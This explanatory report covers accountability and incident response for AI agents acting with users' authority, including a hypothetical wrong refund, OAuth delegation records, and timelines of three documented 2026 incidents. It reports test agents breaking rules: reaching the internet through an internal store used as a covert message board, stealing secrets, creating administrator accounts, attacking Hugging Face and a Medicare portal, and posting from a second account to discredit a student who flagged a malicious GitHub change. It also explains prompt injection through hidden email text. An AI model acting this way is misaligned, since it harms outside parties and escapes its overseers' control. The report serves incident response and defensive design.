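# Accountability and incident response when AI agents act on users' behalf

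## How an AI agent acts with someone else's authority

An AI agent is a language model connected to outside software so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, change program code, move data and make payments. These tasks require access to systems, which an agent usually gets by using the authority of an employee or of the company itself. When one of its actions does harm, people have to stop the agent, find out what it did and why, tell those affected and decide who is responsible for the damage. Security teams call this work incident response, and they developed their established procedures for it largely to deal with human intruders and malicious software.

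An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the results back. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that such systems act with limited human supervision. The person who sets the goal has therefore often not seen or approved the individual steps.

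### A wrong refund

Suppose a customer service employee at a furniture retailer has fallen behind and tells her agent to clear the overdue complaints. The agent makes a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, and fetches 23 emails from the complaints mailbox. In one of them, a customer reports that a £40 lamp arrived broken. Further down the same thread is an older exchange about a £400 sofa. The agent makes another tool call, to the retailer's payment service, and refunds the sofa. It then sends the customer an apology, closes the complaint and goes on to the next email.

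The employee is the agent's principal, the person or organisation whose authority an agent uses. She in turn acts for the retailer, whose money it is. She let the agent use her authority by connecting it to the payment service, which issued an access token. An access token is a digital pass, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a service within set permissions. When the payment service receives the refund request, it checks the token. The token is genuine, has not expired and allows refunds of up to £500, so the service pays.

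None of these checks establishes who is holding the token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, explains that any person or program holding an ordinary "bearer" token can present it. The payment service then adds a line to its audit log, the record of who did what, when, and to which system. The line contains the time, the amount, the order number and the employee's name, but does not mention an agent.

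In many logs, an agent's request on a user's behalf looks exactly like the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Specialists call this impersonation. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent still acts with the user's authority but the record names the agent as a separate actor.

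The retailer might instead have given the agent a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. Several programs often share one. If the agent used the same account as the nightly billing job and two other agents, the log line would identify neither the employee nor the agent. Reid and colleagues advise against both borrowed user credentials and makeshift service accounts, and recommend that each agent have its own lasting identity, tied to a named owner.

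A fuller record of the refund may well exist in a trace, which links all the steps of one task, from the request through model outputs and tool calls to the result. Here it would show the employee's instruction, the email thread, the model's intermediate text and the call that issued the refund. But the trace is stored with the agent's harness or its vendor, while the audit log is stored with the payment service. A bookkeeper who starts from a log line with a colleague's name on it has no particular reason to look for a trace.

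Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of their organisations, 31% let agents operate under human user identities, 43% relied on shared service accounts and 68% could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The general picture agrees with that of NIST specialists, who concluded from public comments and talks with industry that people now commonly hand their own credentials to agents. They single out financial transactions as especially awkward, because a party must not be able to deny afterwards that it authorised a payment. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public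 how to bind an agent's action back to a human's authorisation.

### What incident response expects to find

NIST also publishes the standard American guidance on incident response. Its 2012 edition divided the work into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the edition now in force, spread the same work over six broader functions, since incidents have become frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months where it once took a day or two. For following a single case the older phases remain handy, in slightly simplified form:

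- **Preparation.** The organisation decides who may shut down which systems, keeps logs and backups, and writes down what counts as an incident.
- **Detection.** Staff and monitoring software look for unusual events, and analysts judge whether an event amounts to an incident.
- **Containment.** Responders stop the harm from spreading, for instance by disconnecting a machine or disabling a login.
- **Recovery.** They restore the affected systems and data.
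- **Review.** They look for underlying causes and change how the organisation works. The 2025 edition recommends sharing lessons as they emerge, without waiting for recovery to finish.

These phases are written with an attacker in mind. The guidance defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable use policies. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. It recommends monitoring for stolen credentials, malware, phishing and data leaks. Human resources may also join the response if the organisation suspects an employee of causing an incident on purpose.

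None of this monitoring would flag the refund, because the token was genuine, the permission covered refunds, the amount was below the limit and the employee's computer was clean. It is harder to say whether there was "lawful authority", because the employee was entitled to issue refunds and had delegated that power to the agent, though hardly for this refund. The refund could still meet the definition under the clause about policies if it broke a rule that the retailer treated as a security or acceptable use rule. A company that wants its responders to handle such mistakes as incidents therefore has to include them in its criteria beforehand.

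*Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy RockCyber, points out that playbooks assume a person, or malware using stolen credentials, whereas an agent holds valid credentials, stays within its permissions and produces effects that its principal never intended. An access check can establish that a credential permits a payment, but not that the employee's request justified it. This gap was small with conventional software. South observes that a button click is itself a clear record of what the user wanted, while an agent has to work out the extent of its authority from loosely worded text. The instruction "clear the overdue complaints" is especially loose.

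It may be sensible to treat a single wrong refund by an agent as an ordinary error, as companies have always done when a tired employee with valid credentials and full permission makes the same mistake. But the employee would probably remember what she had read and could explain herself, and her lapse would end with her. The agent could repeat the error in the 22 emails it still has to process, and dozens of colleagues may be running the same agent with the same instructions and tools. The log would also lead investigators to a person who only gave a vague order.

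Responders also cannot tell at the outset whether the refund was an error. The customer, or somebody else, might have hidden text in the email instructing any agent that read it to refund the larger order, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) separate safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reporting, they write, presumes a clear attacker and a clear victim. The refund would be a safety matter if the agent misread the email and a security matter if someone planted an instruction in it, but the payment log would contain the same line in both cases. They also stress that an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, while one with a simpler AI system may involve only one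 input and one output. The payment log records only the last step of that sequence.

The same difficulty affects containment, which usually starts with disabling the login. In the refund case, cancelling the token would stop further payments made with it, but it would not correct whatever led the agent to the wrong order, and the next agent to receive a valid token could repeat the mistake. RockCyber goes too far for this case when it contends that disabling an agent's login often does nothing because the credential was never the problem.

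### What happened, what caused it and who answers for it

When the retailer investigates, its staff will probably ask several questions at once. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, criticizes current practice for conflating the questions of what happened, what caused it, and who is accountable. It argues that each question has its own standard of evidence.

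The agent fetched the emails, read a particular thread, called the payment service and moved £400. A good trace can establish this sequence almost completely and still leave the cause open. Possible causes include the vague instruction, the old exchange about the sofa, the model's reading of it, and a payment tool that accepts any order number without checking whether the goods came back. Several of these may have been necessary together. To determine which mattered, investigators have to establish what the agent would have done if one of them had been different, and a list of events does not contain that information.

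Who is responsible for the refund depends on rules and agreements as well as on causes. Even if the model's misreading was the decisive cause, the model cannot be held responsible because, as Reid and colleagues note, an AI system cannot be sanctioned. Responsibility could fall on the employee, the retailer, the agent's vendor or perhaps the maker of the payment tool. Sardianos and colleagues claim that regulators and courts require an answer only to the question of who is responsible. But their own account of the European duties for high-risk AI suggests that regulators also ask about causes, since a report of a serious incident must describe the causal link where one is established or reasonably likely.

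Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide the ground somewhat differently. Their questions are what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance takes the place of cause, which suits an auditor better than an engineer. More useful still is their distinction between three terms that people tend to treat as synonyms:

- **Accountability** is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations.
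- **Auditability** is a property of the system. It produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
- **Auditing** is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds above £250, but none of its records has a field for approvals. Even a sound audit of every entry couldn't determine whether the £400 refund broke the rule, so the system lacks auditability for that rule. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a separate verdict from "comply" and "violate", and prove that when a field of this kind is missing, the rule remains undecidable however many events the system logs.

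From this they conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from their definition of accountability. In the everyday sense, someone can still be held accountable for a loss without any evidence. The retailer is £400 short whatever its logs contain, and it may well blame the employee whose name is on the entry, but without evidence it cannot show that the blame is justified.

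### From the action to the full account

Responders and regulators often ask how long an incident took. The answer depends on which start and end points they use, so it helps to distinguish seven points in time. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the agent.

| Point in time | What it marks | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent takes the step that does harm | Monday, 10:04: the payment service pays out £400 |
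| First signal | A person or a monitoring tool first has evidence that something is wrong | Wednesday: a bookkeeper notices a refund for a sofa that never came back |
| Recognition as an incident | Those in charge decide that the evidence meets their criteria for an incident | Thursday, 09:30: the employee says that she issued no such refund, and the security team opens a case |
| Containment | The agent can do no further harm | Thursday, 09:50: the team halts the agent and cancels its token |
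| Attribution | The team establishes which agent, operator and principal stand behind the action | Thursday afternoon: the team matches the payment to a tool call in the agent's trace |
| Notification | The organisation formally informs those affected, and regulators where the law requires it | Friday: the retailer writes to the customer |
| Full reconstruction | The team can set out what the agent did, in what order and under which inputs | The following Tuesday: the team has worked through all 23 complaints |

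Nelson and colleagues distinguish an adverse event, which is any event with a negative consequence, from an incident, which an organisation declares once the event meets its criteria. This distinction allows for a gap between a signal and its recognition. In the refund case, the gap lasted a day because the bookkeeper had good reason to assume from the log that a colleague had made a mistake.

Authors use "attribution" to mean different things. Reid and colleagues mean assigning causal responsibility. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean finding the operator who deployed an agent, which is closer to the meaning in the table. The paper also shows why attribution should have a separate entry from containment. In 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent before anyone had connected the intrusion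 to OpenAI.

The order of the later points can also vary. A company may have to notify a regulator while it is still reconstructing events, and it may identify the agent before stopping it. Nian and colleagues propose a further measure, audit detection latency, which is the time from a violation until somebody can determine that it was a violation. A first signal does not end that interval, and the interval never ends if the records lack the field needed to make the determination.

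The retailer contained its incident 20 minutes after recognizing it, but almost three days after the agent acted. The agent still held a working token throughout that time.

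## How long detection, containment and notification took in documented incidents

Few real incidents have left records that allow the same measurements as the refund, but three from mid-2026 have, in places to the minute. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Agents under test at a British government institute tried to get malicious code into a public software project. These were all research and test agents rather than agents working for customers, and many of them were running with safeguards switched off. Their operators also had security staff and detailed logs that a furniture retailer would probably lack. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless otherwise stated.

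### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board and a route to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and found that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

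OpenAI had signals long before the attack. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about port sweeps, in which a program tries many network connections to find which respond. On-call staff traced the sweeps to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

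The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity overloaded Artifactory. A second alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

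The fix was quick, but it did not last. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. The responders had closed the weaknesses they knew about. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the rebuild, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about it or understand its importance. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of several agent incidents, also observes that evaluations resumed before anyone had connected the shared communication with the repeated probing of boundaries.

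Hugging Face contained the agents' intrusion in about 2 days and 10 hours. The first confirmed data from one of its production servers reached the agents at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut network access (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). Some accounts give four and a half days because they count from 02:28 on 9 July, the start of the log window in Hugging Face's own summary (reproduced in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). At that point the agents were still preparing their attack on other companies' machines. Hugging Face later corrected its wording to separate the two durations (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

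It is harder to say how much of the 2 days and 10 hours went on detection, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no time for the first alert. It credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that correlated signals from the company's security tools. noze reports that several of those tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity, so the signals were not connected while the agents were at work. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

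Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not who was running the system. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. For three days the two companies were in contact without realising that OpenAI had been running the agents behind the attack.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual activity involving the access rights of the research environment's Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets (a category that includes passwords and access keys), took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after the agents created it.

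This alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the company at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. The companies therefore established who was behind the attack nine days after the first data left Hugging Face, seven days after Hugging Face cut off access and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly. OpenAI published its own disclosure on 21 July.

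The containment on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert, was only the first step. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. If containment means that no copy of the model is still running, it took ten days from the alert.

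The dates of the intrusion are better supported than the times of OpenAI's response. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the incident, notes that OpenAI, Hugging Face and the independent reviewers agree on the basic sequence, although complete transcripts and infrastructure records are not public. Hugging Face's logs also support the intrusion dates. Evidence for the alerts, the decision of 27 June and the shutdowns comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues left the company's investigation process out of their scope. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

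### The Medicare statistics portal

On Friday 19 June, between about 4am and 5am eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached patient records. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reconstructed the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

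Nobody appears to have noticed the breach when it happened. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the government's systems did not detect it and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the investigation would look into why. OpenAI found the breach later, when it searched records of billions of agent runs. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (Information Age) reports that the company started that search because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, the June breach might still be unknown. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

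OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling Australia. Its email reached Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42am Australian time on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. Staff found it 35 and a half hours later, at 2.12pm on Friday, during what the agency calls a daily sweep of that inbox. A sweep during office hours on Thursday would have found it a day earlier.

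The agency's security team began validating the report on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday, penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with permission, helped confirm the flaw. The agency escalated the incident but rated its impact as low. At 5.26pm it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, and at 6pm it took the portal offline.

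Notification further up the government took longer still. The agency's head of information security had planned to raise the matter at a regular catch-up, but briefed the responsible minister's advisers on Thursday 17 September. The minister's office told the prime minister's office on Saturday 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator also learned of the incident that day. When the minister's office asked whether the institute was involved, the head of information security replied that the agency had first worked on verification, mitigation and the search for further intrusions. That order of work is defensible for an ordinary software flaw, but it meant that the government's AI specialists had no part in the first week of the response to an AI agent.

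From the agent's access to the moment the portal went offline, about 88 and a half days passed:

- For up to 54 days, neither side had any record of a breach.
- For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and Australia did not.
- For 5 days and 15 hours, the government had OpenAI's email. It was unread for the first 35 and a half hours.

OpenAI is therefore solely responsible for about a third of the total time. Its share rises to 94% if it is also held responsible for the first 54 days, on the view that an operator ought to know what its agents do. But the government also failed to notice an intrusion into its own server. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The figures support his complaint, although his own officials took most of a week to act on a report that described the flaw.

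OpenAI had found no sign that the agent kept any access after June, so taking the portal offline served to protect it from anyone else who might discover the same flaw, not to stop the agent. This makes the delay less alarming than a similar one would have been at Hugging Face, because the agents there were collecting more credentials every hour.

Published figures for the time before notification differ by a day. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives 84 days, which fits a count from 18 June to 10 September. That count would mix time zones, because 18 June is the date of the breach in UTC and 10 September is the date of the email in Australia. Eastern Australia was ten hours ahead of UTC, and in either zone the gap is 83 days, from 19 June to 10 September in Australia or from 18 June to 9 September in UTC. Anyone compiling an incident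 timeline from two countries' records should convert all times to one zone before counting.

### A test that ended within an hour

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the exercise began examining the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. AISI declared an incident and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert,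 it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

The hour covers only the last part of the incident. The agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, between two and three and a half days before the alert. Willison (2026) describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that shows the most serious sequence lasting 34.5 hours. During that time, an outsider warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) names him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent responded by posting from a second account to discredit him. Demir had recognised the danger while the agent was still active, but the accounts belonged to invented people, and he had no obvious way to find out that a British institute could switch the agent off.

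AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, which detected the traffic after the fact. The institute accepts that monitoring designed to follow the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It notified GitHub before making the incident public on 4 August, a week after the alert.

### The intervals compared

The table uses the points in time from the refund case for all three incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion has two columns because the attacked company and the operator each ran its own response.

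| Interval | Hugging Face intrusion: OpenAI | Hugging Face intrusion: Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action to first signal | 8 days 7 hours | No time in its disclosure | Up to 54 days | 2 to 3½ days |
| First signal to containment | 5 hours 34 minutes | No time in its disclosure | At least 34 days | Under 1 hour |
| Action to containment | 8 days 13 hours | 2 days 10 hours | About 88½ days | 2 to 3½ days |
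| Action to attribution | 9 days | 9 days | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 83 for the government | 2 to 3½ days |
| Action to notification | 9 days, to Hugging Face | 5 days, to the public | 83 days, to the government | Up to 10 days, to GitHub |

For the Hugging Face intrusion, "action" means the first confirmed release of data at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI's "containment" means the first shutdowns on 19 July. For the Medicare portal, "first signal" means OpenAI's internal record, and "containment" means the portal going offline.

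OpenAI's result depends on which alert counts as the first signal. The table uses the alert of 19 July, which led to the discovery. If the alert of 27 June is used instead, the signal came 14 days before the intrusion and 22 days before the shutdown. An organisation that reports only the time from the last alert to containment can therefore look fast even after missing several earlier chances. Even the figure of 8 days and 7 hours makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the alert of 19 July was about something else and there is no record of an OpenAI alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself.

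### What separated the fast response from the slow ones

Much of the elapsed time passed because the operators had no signal that something was wrong. This accounts for up to 54 of the 88 and a half days in the Medicare case and nearly all of the delay at AISI. Both operators had records of what the agent was doing, but nobody was checking them as they came in. OpenAI found the Medicare breach once it searched its records, and Anthropic, another AI developer, found incidents the same way. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found cases ranging from basic access failures to the publication of a malicious software package.

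In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had the signals, and its on-call staff understood a good part of them on 27 June. But they probably judged them against what a hacking test usually looks like. Port sweeps are normal when an agent's task is to break into software, and nothing the responders are known to have seen that day showed harm to an outsider. AISI's staff were also running a hacking test, but within minutes they saw a malicious proposal on a public website. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident only a week earlier, which made it easier for them to believe that a test agent might attack real people.

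Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. On 5 July OpenAI went much further than halting one run, yet agents in later runs were back on the internet within three days. OpenAI had trained its internal research model while the message board existed, and agents using that model recreated the board after the rebuild. As with the refund, cutting off access did not remove the cause. The alert was useful mainly because it gave two weeks' notice of a pattern. To use that notice, someone would have had to connect the port sweeps with what another team had seen in May and bring both to people with the authority to suspend the evaluations. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is now drawing up fixed triggers for escalation.

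Escalation also slowed the Medicare response, but it had a limited effect on containment because the portal was already offline when the prime minister's office heard of the breach. The four days between reading the email and taking the portal offline, including a weekend, did more to prolong the exposure.

Notification took longer whenever a message had to pass from one organisation to another. OpenAI had confirmed a breach of a government server and reported it through an inbox meant for tips from the public. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July through an ordinary customer enquiry, while the details that would have revealed the connection were still split between two sets of evidence. Reports can also be misrouted within a company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed silent for weeks about agents that had taken over a German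 wiki as a message board. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had treated that episode as a research finding but handled the Hugging Face attack through its security incident process. AISI could contain its incident without outside help because the people who received the alert could reach the people running the test, and together they could stop every agent involved.

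The smaller scale must also have helped AISI, which had 122 runs to end and review. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments.

The day of the week may also have mattered. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday, the attack on Hugging Face's servers began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia waited from Friday afternoon until Monday for its first technical checks. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning. With so few cases, this could be coincidence, and OpenAI's on-call staff did investigate on the Saturday. Still, agents work through weekends, and a company that runs them needs someone on duty with the authority to stop them.

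### The lack of systematic data

Three incidents are too few to establish a typical detection time, and there appears to be no larger dataset that could. The closest is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue drawn from public documents, METR's own testing and company reports. METR cautions that public information about an incident is often very limited, which makes the incident hard to grade and interpret. Measuring how long a response took requires still more detail, because each interval needs two reliable dates. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents so far and wants AI companies to track them systematically, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigation of the worst ones.

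Databases built from news coverage add a further problem, because the date of an entry may be when the press reported an incident rather than when it happened. The OECD's incident monitor lists the AISI case as *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) and dates it to 20 August, when the press covered the student's part in it. AISI had contained the incident 23 days earlier.

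Even a better catalogue would omit incidents that nobody has detected, as the Medicare breach was until OpenAI went looking for it. Because these incidents have the longest detection times, averages from disclosed cases will make detection look faster than it is. Containment times could be biased in either direction, because companies might prefer to publish the cases they handled well, while outsiders tend to expose the ones that went badly.

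The figures are also a poor guide to incidents involving agents that act for ordinary users. OpenAI and AISI owned their agents, kept the transcripts and could end every run without asking a customer. A retailer that rents an agent may have to ask the vendor for the trace before it can establish that an agent was involved. But the retailer would rarely face hundreds of agents working together, and its bookkeeper would probably notice a missing £400 sooner than a government noticed an outsider reading files on its server.

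## Recording who authorised an action and what led to it

Before an incident, a company decides whose identity an agent uses, what its harness saves and who can alter the saved records. These decisions largely determine whether responders can later trace an action to the agent and work out what led to it, and how quickly they can do so.

### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent can use its user's token, share a service account with other programs, or have its own identity and act by delegation. In the refund case, each arrangement would leave a different line in the payment service's log. In the invented lines below, `j.malik` is the employee who told the agent to clear the complaints.

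```
Borrowed token
Mon 10:04:12 refund order=7731 amount=GBP400 user=j.malik

Shared service account
Mon 10:04:12 refund order=7731 amount=GBP400 user=svc-billing

Own identity, with delegation
Mon 10:04:12 refund order=7731 amount=GBP400 user=j.malik
             actor=complaints-agent request=8f3c
```

When an agent acts with Malik's token, the first hint of its involvement comes when she denies issuing the refunds, as happened at the retailer. If she had also issued refunds by hand that morning, nobody could tell from the log which were hers and which were the agent's.

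When programs share an account, the investigator has only a list of the programs that can use it and indirect clues such as network addresses and running times. Disabling the account would also stop the nightly billing job, so responders may hesitate. Static API keys, fixed strings that many services accept in place of a login, have similar weaknesses. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against them for agents because they convey no identity and usually stay valid for a long time. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors work for OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and other companies.

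If the agent has its own identity, it appears in the log beside Malik, and the request number leads to the matching trace. The drawback is that somebody has to create, renew and retire an identity for every agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of software identities to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1, which may help explain why administrators reuse accounts.

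### How a token can name both the user and the agent

Delegation needs a token that names two parties. The usual way to get one is an extension of OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let an app access an account. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade the tokens it has for a new one. In the refund case the exchange would work like this:

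1. Malik logs in, and the harness receives a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The harness also holds a token that identifies the agent, the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, which issues the retailer's tokens. It names the payment service as the place where it wants to use the new token, and it can ask for narrow permissions, such as refunds only.
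4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and applies the retailer's policy on who may act for whom.
5. The server issues a new token, and the harness presents it to the payment service.

The harness does all of this without the model. Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must have no access to credentials, so that hidden text in an email cannot cause it to reveal them.

Decoded, the new token might contain the following fields, along with an expiry time:

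```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "sub": "j.malik@retailer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "complaints-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the token's issuer, the service that should accept it, and the permissions it carries. The subject, `sub`, is the person on whose behalf the request is made. The actor, `act`, is the party making the request.

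If the harness sends only Malik's token, the result can only be impersonation, and the new token has no `act` field. Sending both tokens does not guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. Even then, the actor appears in the payment service's log only if the service copies it there, which the standard does not require. A retailer could therefore set up token exchange correctly and still get a log line that identifies only Malik.

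Suppose the complaints agent hands the payment over to a second agent that specialises in refunds. The server can record the handover by placing one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "j.malik@retailer.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "refund-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "complaints-agent" }
}
```

The innermost name is the earliest actor, here the complaints agent, which began the work for Malik and passed it to the refund agent. The refund agent now holds the token. When the payment service decides whether to allow the refund, it must consider only the outer fields and the current actor. Under the standard, any earlier actors are "informational only".

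The exchange does not closely link the old tokens to the new one, and the standard does not generally require a server to pass a cancellation from one to the other. So if the security team cancels Malik's original token, the agent's exchanged token may keep working until it expires.

### What the chain of actors does not prove

The authorization server normally signs the finished token, so the payment service can verify that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that every earlier handover took place. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the presence of earlier actors in a reissued token does not mean the issuer has independently authenticated them. If one server enters a false name, the next can copy it without detecting that it is false.

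A false chain can also arise from genuine tokens. The standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised program could submit Malik's token from one job with an agent's token from another, and the server could then sign a record of a delegation that Malik never made. An optional field in the token, `may_act`, lists the parties that may act for its subject. This would keep out an unknown agent but would not prevent misuse of an approved one.

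Even an accurate chain records only who held the authority. It does not include Malik's instruction, so it cannot show whether she wanted anyone to refund a sofa. It also does not prove that a payment followed, since an agent can obtain a token and never use it. It may not identify a single running program either, because if Malik had two copies of the complaints agent open at 10:04, both might carry the same name.

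### Proposals for better delegation records

Engineers have submitted Internet-Drafts to the IETF that propose remedies for several of these gaps. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. McGuinness's April version, for instance, was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

The drafts put the agent's name in different fields. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`, which OAuth already uses for the application requesting access, and keep the user in `sub`. McGuinness objects that when one registered application runs many agents, `client_id` identifies the product and not the agent that acted. His profile names the agent in `act`, along with the organisation whose naming system the name comes from and a label for the type of actor, such as `ai_agent`. A retailer that registers each agent as a separate application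 could use `client_id`, but a vendor that runs thousands of customers' agents under one registration needs the extra detail in `act`. An IETF draft on agent instances gives each running copy of an agent its own identity and sets rules for the sub-agents it starts.

Other drafts try to make the chain verifiable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) would replace the nested `act` field with an ordered record that reveals tampering. A related IETF draft defines six versions of the chain, which differ in how many actors they disclose and whether each actor has to sign proof of its own step. An IETF draft on actor receipts uses signed receipts to record which issuer added each actor. Receipts from issuers seem more useful to an investigator who suspects one of the agents, because a compromised agent could sign a false statement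 about its own step.

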